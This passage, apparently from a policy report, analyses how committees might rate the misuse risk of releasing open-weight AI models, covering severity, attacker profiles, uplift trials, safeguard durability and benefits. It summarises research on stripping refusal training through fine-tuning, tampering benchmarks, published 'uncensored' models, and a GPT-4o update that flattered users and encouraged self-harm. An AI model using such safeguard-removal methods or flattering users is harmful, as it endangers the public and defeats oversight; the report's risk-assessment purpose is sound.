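The last of these levels still has no upper limit, since human extinction would be far worse than COVID-19. Adding another level would only move the problem to the new one, and committees would disagree more often about where a model belongs. It would help more to write an estimated range beside the rating, such as "1,000 to 100,000 deaths", and to note whether anyone could repair the harm. OpenAI already uses a similar test of whether harm can be repaired. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate, or would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

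### Evidence for biological and cyber ratings

Severity is rated on the assumption that the misuse succeeds, so evidence for it can come from events unrelated to AI. COVID-19 killed millions of people, which is good evidence of the harm a new contagious pathogen can do, whatever its origin. OpenAI uses similar reasoning for its estimate of millions of deaths, citing agents with high mortality that spread easily and the shortage of defences against them. The company also puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because the potential severity is higher. Unlike the harm from a chemical weapon, an infection can spread from the people first exposed to many others.

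The case for a high severity rating is strong for contagious agents but weaker for "biological misuse" in general, because some pathogens and toxins barely spread from person to person. A committee should therefore name the kind of agent it means.

Malik and ul Haq's evidence adds little to an assessment of severity. They claim that people have prompted models to outline the synthesis of hazardous biological compounds, but cite a paper on synthetic biology that they date to 2020. That is before the release of GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, which the same introduction gives as examples of models now in everyday use. Stronger evidence for the claim would show what models can do, but still wouldn't establish how many people an attack would kill.

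In cybersecurity, evidence about capability is now much better than evidence about severity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

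The harm would depend on who owns the systems and what the intruder does next. The same skill could expose a shop's customer list or stop an industrial plant. OpenAI argues that the harm could be catastrophic because one attacker might hack military or industrial systems. That scenario is credible, but it is not a measurement of damage. Severity also depends on the victims' ability to recover, and Tse and colleagues include "societal resilience" among the four factors they use to estimate likelihood and severity. A high rating for a model like Astra is reasonable if it is based on the reasonable worst case, though the range of possible losses is wide.

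The evidence is thinnest for disinformation, the harm that OpenAI worried about with GPT-2. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it has only begun to work out how to assess harmful manipulation. A confident severity rating of "medium" for GPT-2 therefore looks premature.

Committees should also be careful about borrowing a developer's published risk rating, because it may already account for safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates a version of its Muse Spark model as "high risk" without safeguards, because tests could not rule out that it would materially contribute to catastrophic outcomes. With safeguards, it rates the remaining risk as "moderate or lower". Teaching a model to refuse requests makes an attack less likely without making a successful one less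 deadly. Copying "moderate" into the severity row would therefore count Meta's safeguards twice, once there and again under mitigation availability.

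## Exploitability and the risk a release adds

Raters score severity on the assumption that someone succeeds in misusing a model. Exploitability is how little skill, money, time and access that person needs to succeed.

Malik and ul Haq give each model a single exploitability rating, which doesn't account for who is trying to misuse it. A model that can explain why an experiment failed might save a trained team weeks but be nearly useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do, separately for each kind of user. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the information, and insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain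 least in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest gain could matter more for a state than for other users because it has the specialists and laboratories to use it.

### Describing the attacker

Developers often describe potential attackers vaguely. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor, meaning a person or group that might misuse a model, from the safety policies of twelve developers. The AI company Magic describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing power. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some describe no one. Two companies can therefore report tests of the same risk while assuming quite different attackers.

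Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and fills them in for two imaginary cases.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Lone extremist researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Invents new techniques | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models |
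| Prior domain knowledge | Nothing relevant | Intuitive mastery | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Large permanent facilities | A shared university laboratory | Purpose-built and under the group's control |
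| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months | One day to one week |

These two attackers need different help, though someone using a single scale might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning and logistics, and would recruit participants with expertise. The criminals know little about their targets, so the test should measure how much of the missing knowledge a model supplies.

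The tiers allow 12,500 combinations, and a committee could examine only a handful. It is also easy to put an attacker in the wrong tier. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second tier, for people who run their own models. Zhang also puts the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in the tier for groups that own theirs. Still, such mistakes are much easier to spot in six written ratings than in the phrase "low-skilled".

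### How one team can lower the bar for everyone

Tse and colleagues use a simpler scale with four types of actor:

- **Ordinary users** don't modify a model. They rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools and a single server.
- **Professional teams** can retrain a model fully and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

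An open-weight release reaches all four kinds of actor at once. Tse and colleagues argue that the way these actors interact matters more than what any one of them can do alone. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done so and published the result. The thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face show how common this is.

A committee should therefore rate exploitability by the skill needed to use an altered copy, since only one team has to make it. A republished copy makes up for missing technical sophistication, and for some missing knowledge if the team has also trained the model in a harmful field. It doesn't supply the money, time, colleagues or laboratory space that are also on Zhang's list. The problem of republished copies is probably worst for misuse that happens entirely on a computer, such as fraud.

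### Downloading a model and running it

People who have a model's files may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing. Zhang puts the price of one Nvidia H100 chip at about $40,000, so 64 would cost about $2.6 million. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes.

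For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That seems right for people who want to run or retrain such a model privately. Others can rent the chips or pay a company that already hosts the model. A hosting company can watch for abuse and close accounts, so its customers give up some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to an attacker. Exploitability can therefore differ for the same person depending on whether they use a hosted copy of Kimi K3 or try to run a private one.

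### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, provide the cheapest evidence and are easy to repeat, but they usually test the model without a human user. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew how much this ability would help a beginner do laboratory work.

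Expert red-teaming can reveal problems that fixed questions miss, but the results depend heavily on who the testers are and what resources they have. If two biologists try for a week and fail, that is weak evidence about what a larger team could do in six months.

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. This comes closest to measuring exploitability directly, although the choice of task can determine the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the team had expert scores. But they didn't get the most out of the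 models, which often did better alone.

Other trials have found much less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers human studies from 2023 to 2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A randomised exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and neither did an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. A later trial found uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the weaker Sonnet 4. These figures shouldn't be compared directly, because the studies used different models, people and tasks.

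### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about beginners doing physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. They registered their plan in advance and judged success without knowing who was in which group.

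Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 without. The difference could be due to chance.

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect on completion.

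On Zhang's scales, these participants had little knowledge and no colleagues, but they had two months and a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone novice might struggle to get. The trial is informative about people in that position, but much less so about a trained team, which can already do the bench work and may want help with other tasks.

The models are also old now. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with planning that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. Twelve people completed the whole task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so bad advice may explain some of the failures that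 looked like a lack of practical skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models were worse at handling badly written questions. They expect a future trial could find more uplift. A committee shouldn't use the 2025 result to rate a current model as hard to exploit.

Even a precise measure of uplift wouldn't give the change in risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is a judgement, but it makes sense that the increase in risk is smaller than the uplift, because most people who become better at laboratory work have no wish to hurt anyone, and those who do still face other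 obstacles.

### Testing the worst case for gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier developers for measuring how often the released version refused dangerous requests, since an attacker can train the refusals away. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

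The OpenAI team trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it further to improve its biology and cybersecurity skills. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. The other results depended on the field:

- **Biology:** The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1. It remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.
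- **Cybersecurity:** The extra training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that offline, but so many attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology concerns help for novices. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss also fell short of High in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly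 advancing the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

Testing an expert attacker against a threshold about novices makes sense because an expert could republish the altered model for novices to use. But Wallace and colleagues relied on test scores and didn't measure how much the altered model would help actual novices.

They also point out errors in both directions. Their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. But they didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A third difficulty is that techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving after its release, and the weights tested in 2025 are still available to anyone who develops a better method.

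### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with rival models concerned marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. The four-criterion matrix has no row for marginal risk, although it was central to OpenAI's decisions on GPT-2 and gpt-oss.

A model can have high exploitability but low marginal risk, or the reverse. Anyone could use a new chatbot to write scam emails, so it is highly exploitable, but it adds almost no risk if dozens of similar chatbots are already available. A model that only a trained team could misuse is less exploitable, but it might add a great deal of risk if it were the first to offer that team a dangerous capability.

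Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
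6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For scam emails, step 2 would cover the scams that people already write by hand, and step 3 would cover spam filters and bank checks. For step 4, the committee would need to know whether the new model would let scammers reach or fool more people than before. A demonstration that it writes convincing scams would not be enough.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this approach to earlier research on misuse and found too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk of open models. In 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

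The comparison also has to cover more than one actor. Commey argues that a release adds most to people who lack a substitute, meaning another model or tool with roughly the same capability. A well-funded spy agency may already have one, so an open release could add little to its capabilities but a lot to a petty criminal's. The same release could also help a small hospital defend itself. It is hard to estimate how soon each of them would find a substitute without the release.

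### How far open models trail closed ones

The best available measure of substitute models for hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

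The lower end comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On these tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The upper end of the four-to-seven-month range comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. The range therefore describes the best open model on each kind of test, and some strong open models were further behind.

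Open models were cheaper to run, too. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

The simulated networks had no active defenders. The institute used only a few simulations, so it considers their results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the results probably understate their ability slightly. The estimate covers only cybersecurity and does not predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In a later joint test with its US counterpart, reported by Aspen Digital, the institute found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but significantly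 below the newest closed models.

Commey cautions that a gap between release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. An attacker might steal a closed model or get past its safeguards before an open equivalent appears. Another might wait months after an open release because the model is too expensive to run.

The estimate bears on a common argument for releasing weights, that people can already get the same capability elsewhere. If "elsewhere" means a hosted model with monitoring and safeguards, an open copy still adds risk, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can cut off their access. If it means an equally capable open model, the argument is much stronger. Wallace and colleagues made both comparisons, using a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.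 This is a cautious upper limit for the hosted model, but it makes the open release look like a smaller change than it was, since real users of o3 faced safeguards and could lose access.

### Small steps that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a committee scores dangerous capability out of 100, considers 60 unacceptable, and approves any model that scores no more than 4 points above the best open model. If the best open model scores 40, developers can release models at 44, 48, 52, 56 and then 60. Each one passes, although the committee would have rejected the fifth at the start.

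The open models available for comparison change quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Less than a year later, UK AISI judged GLM-5.2 the most capable open model for hacking, and Kimi K3 soon surpassed it.

A writer for Lawfare argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for several kinds of hacking and that "the genie is out of the bottle", a kind of argument that worries critics. This is a good reason for organisations to strengthen their defences, but a weaker reason to release a more capable model, because an attacker who has a useful tool can still benefit from a better one.

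Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reply that withholding a model achieves little if someone else will soon publish an equivalent. That may be true for a single developer, but if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others', and nobody is responsible for the combined risk.

Wallace and colleagues accept the objection and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. In the example above, a fixed limit just below 60 would stop the fifth release, however small the increase from the fourth. The limit would also have to apply to other developers, because once one of them had published a model at 60, the rest could again argue that holding back theirs would prevent little harm.

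Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases has changed how much further risk is acceptable. These reviews would catch slow growth in that effect, but developers can't withdraw models they have already released, so the reviews would need to happen while capabilities were still some distance from the limit.

A fixed starting point would also help keep a string of earlier open releases from making the next one look harmless. Kapoor and colleagues' method should do this, because they ask about existing risk in the absence of open models. A committee could compare the new model with both the best open model available today and the tools people had on a fixed earlier date. The first comparison shows what withholding the new model might prevent, and the second shows how much risk open releases have added together. The fixed date would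 be somewhat arbitrary, and better defences since then might have offset part of the added risk.

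## Mitigation availability

Mitigation availability is the extent to which defences against a misuse exist and are in place. Defences can be built into the model, placed around it, or set up in the outside world, and how the model is released determines which of them still work afterwards.

Defences built into a model are part of its weights. The most common is refusal training. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

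The host runs the defences around the model, such as checking who its customers are, screening requests and closing accounts. It can also withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

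Parties other than the developer control most of the defences outside the model, including software patches, banks' fraud detection, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. These defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

| Defence | Where it sits | API | Gated download | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model | Stays, but jailbreaks can get past it | Users can remove it | Users can remove it |
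| Filtered training data | In the model | Stays | Harder to undo | Harder to undo |
| Identity checks | Around it | For every account | At the first download only | None by the developer |
| Monitoring and request filters | Around it | Stay | Users can avoid them | Users can avoid them |
| Withdrawal of access | Around it | Stays | New downloads only | Official listing only |
| Patches, DNA screening, fraud detection | In the world | Stay | Stay | Stay |

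Tse and colleagues expect that after an open release, download platforms and companies that run the model for others will take over some identity checks and monitoring. Someone with a private copy can avoid both. Licence terms still apply, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade it.

### Rating mitigation once for each release option

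Malik and ul Haq's matrix has a single rating for mitigation, which the committee uses to choose a form of release. But the defences around a model depend on how it is released, so the committee needs to know the form of release before it can rate mitigation.

Suppose a developer hosts a model that can find software flaws. The developer verifies its customers, uses monitoring that catches most attempts to attack other people's systems, and closes offenders' accounts within hours. The committee reasonably rates these defences as strong, which counts in favour of full release. But if the developer then publishes the weights, the model loses its strongest defence, because anyone can run a private copy outside the monitoring that justified the rating.

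Conversely, a committee that assumes the weights will be public will find the defences weak and may delay release altogether, even though a monitored API would have been acceptable.

The solution is to rate mitigation separately for each release option. The committee can then assess how good the defences would be if the model were offered through an API before deciding how to release it. In the example, the committee might rate the defences as strong for the API and weak for open weights. Gated download would also get a weak rating, because the files can leak, as LLaMA's did.

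Tse and colleagues encountered the same problem when they adapted an earlier risk framework, written for AI models in general, to open weights. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how people deploy the model. All of these require the developer to control the interface between the user and the model, and the developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

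Hosted fine-tuning needs its own rating because customers can train away some of the safeguards while the host keeps control of the model.

### How little fine-tuning removes refusals

Once a model's weights are public, the developer's remaining technical defences are mostly those built into the model, so their durability matters. Researchers often measure durability in fine-tuning steps. At each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and then slightly adjusts the weights.

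According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo standard safety training within dozens of training steps. Developers of tougher defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. A step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but several hundred steps is still little work for an attacker.

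In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, so that the model would still be useful to an attacker. For every model, at least one of these attacks produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

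One of the defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to alter in early tests.

Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, has similar problems. Tse and colleagues cite research that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The knowledge was apparently still in the model but harder to access.

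A committee rating an open-weight release should count the model's refusals as almost no protection against a determined attacker, even if they are worth including to discourage casual misuse.

### "Deep Ignorance" and filtered training data

Filtering is more promising because it leaves less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. The attacker has to teach the model material it never learned.

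O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they removed documents on biological topics relevant to weapons.

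The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from scientific papers on those topics. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

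The team tested the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the test didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added defences but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

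The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question. A user could do the same with a textbook or a search tool.

A method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its processing of a harmful topic, made the models much worse at using the supplied passages. But none of the defences, alone or combined, stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

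This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right document could often read it without the model's help. Filtering might also make a model worse at finding the document. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search for answers in their own field better than other people do. They suspect the same is true of models, but knew of no test of this in large models.

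### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in "Deep Ignorance" would cost an attacker who already had suitable data less than $100 in computing time.

The fine-tuning data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and test questions, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The expense and difficulty would stop many individuals, but if one well-funded group assembled the data and published the altered model, everyone else could use it without that expense.

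In some fields, the data that developers filter out of training are public, so others can fine-tune the model on them. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, and cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The team measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm, so the result does not establish how dangerous the restored model would be.

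Other work suggests that these defences could improve as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

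*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by regularly training the model to get worse at medical text while it was still learning everything else. Bringing the model, which had about 1 billion parameters, up to the level of an unfiltered one took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The larger figure is a twentyfold improvement, but only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The token counts aren't comparable with those in "Deep Ignorance", which used larger models and a different measure of recovery.

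Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can be abusive without any special knowledge. It isn't clear that filtering can work at all for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A committee should therefore rate mitigation separately for each kind of misuse, so that a biology filter doesn't improve a model's rating for cyberattacks.

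Another approach would keep dangerous knowledge in the model but make it removable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies ways to control access to specific capabilities in a model. Maiwald and colleagues explain that such methods confine a capability to a small part of the network, which the developer can remove before release. Trusted users could then get the complete model and everyone else the reduced one, and a committee would rate the two versions separately. Tse and colleagues caution that researchers have demonstrated these methods only at small scale.

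### Existing, deployed and proven defences

In Malik and ul Haq's matrix, a model gets the most favourable rating if defences exist and are ready to deploy. This is a low standard because defences only protect people once they are in use.

Suppose a model can write an attack on a known flaw in a booking system that 1,000 hospitals use. The software's maker published a patch last month, but only 600 hospitals have installed it, so the other 400 are still exposed. If nobody has tested the attack against the patched software, the 600 may be exposed too. A committee that recorded only "patch available" would give the same rating whether all of the hospitals had installed the patch or none had.

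Developers can also deploy a defence without showing that it works. Several large developers filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of those examined had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the filtering's success. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) labels a measure "experimental" if its developers consider it still at the research stage, or if little is known about its drawbacks. Most tamper-resistant training would get this label today.

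The safest approach is to base the rating on defences that are installed and tested by the day of release. The committee can separately list defences it expects later, and reconsider the release when those defences are ready. It should also record who did the testing, because defences against tampering have done much worse when outsiders attacked them.

### Society's defences

Society's own defences are the only ones that don't depend on how a model is released, so an open-weight release relies on them most. Tse and colleagues call a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm "societal resilience". In their framework, a release becomes unacceptable when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years if society becomes more resilient.

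Resilience also varies by place. Anyone in the world can download open weights, and a fraudster can use them against customers of whichever bank has the weakest checks. Similarly, a buyer refused by a DNA supplier that screens orders can try another that doesn't. A committee that considers only the best-protected countries will rate these defences too highly.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities worldwide screening of DNA orders and methods to durably remove dangerous knowledge from open models. A committee shouldn't assume that either is already in place everywhere.

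Open release can strengthen society's defences. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt an open model, run it on their own systems and depend less on a few companies. Whether this reduces the overall risk depends on whether defenders improve faster than attackers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by an AI company that had recently published two open-weight models, acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company proposes starting with monitored access and vetted defenders, and publishing weights only if the evidence supports it.

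Developers can help pay for defences that other organisations run and give those organisations early access, but they can't make a hospital install a patch or a DNA supplier screen its orders. A committee that relies on such defences needs evidence from those organisations, such as how many hospitals have installed the patch or what share of DNA orders suppliers screen.

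## Public benefit of openness

The public benefit of openness is what society gains from an open release beyond what it would gain from narrower access. It can be much smaller than the total value of the model. Suppose a model that reads medical scans would save 1,000 lives a year as open weights and 900 as a hosted service. The benefit of openness is then 100 lives a year, and a committee that records 1,000 is wrongly including the 900 that the hosted service would also save.

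Gated downloads are nearly as hard to control as open weights, so it is more useful to compare open weights with a hosted model that gives vetted researchers deeper access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers make a similar comparison by checking whether staged release or special access for researchers and auditors could achieve the aims of openness at less risk.

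Malik and ul Haq's description of high benefit fits this definition, but their high rating for Llama 2 doesn't, because the vetted access they suggest instead would have provided much of the same benefit.

Raters also need to measure benefit and risk against the same baseline. If an equally capable open model already exists, a new one may add little risk, but it probably adds little benefit too.

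| Benefit | What hosted or vetted access can provide | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Testing through prompts, and deeper audits if the developer agrees | Tests without permission, on a version that doesn't change |
| Safety research | Hosted fine-tuning, and internal access for chosen teams | Any modification, and full view of the model's internal workings |
| Local and private use | Contracts about data handling | Data stay on the user's machines, even offline |
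| Competition | Rival hosted services | Many companies can sell access to the same model |
| Access for poorer countries | Cheap service where the provider operates | Local adaptation, and access that nobody can withdraw |
| Defence | Monitored tools for approved defenders | No provider can refuse the work or see the data |

### Scrutiny and safety research

Outsiders can do a lot of scrutiny without access to a model's weights. For example, they noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery by using the hosted model. The main difficulty is repeating a test later, because the host may have changed or retired the version that researchers used. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to use open-weight models where they can and to justify any use of closed ones.

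Weights matter more for interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model. A developer can let selected researchers do this work on its own servers, but then it chooses who examines its product.

There is good evidence that scientists use open models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 500,000 papers that cite foundation models, large trained models that can be adapted to many tasks. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%, which suggests that the freedom to modify a model is valuable. But nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and image models were the most common kind. Few of these models would raise concerns about release, so the figures are of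 little use for judging the benefit of opening a leading language model.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined the use of language models in a collection of 21 million articles. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of papers that used a single family of models chose an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. Much of the recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, while the share of single-family papers using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not making a general turn towards open science. Some probably chose Qwen because it was cheap or worked well in Chinese, and a hosted model with the same qualities might have served them just as well.

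### Private use and poorer countries

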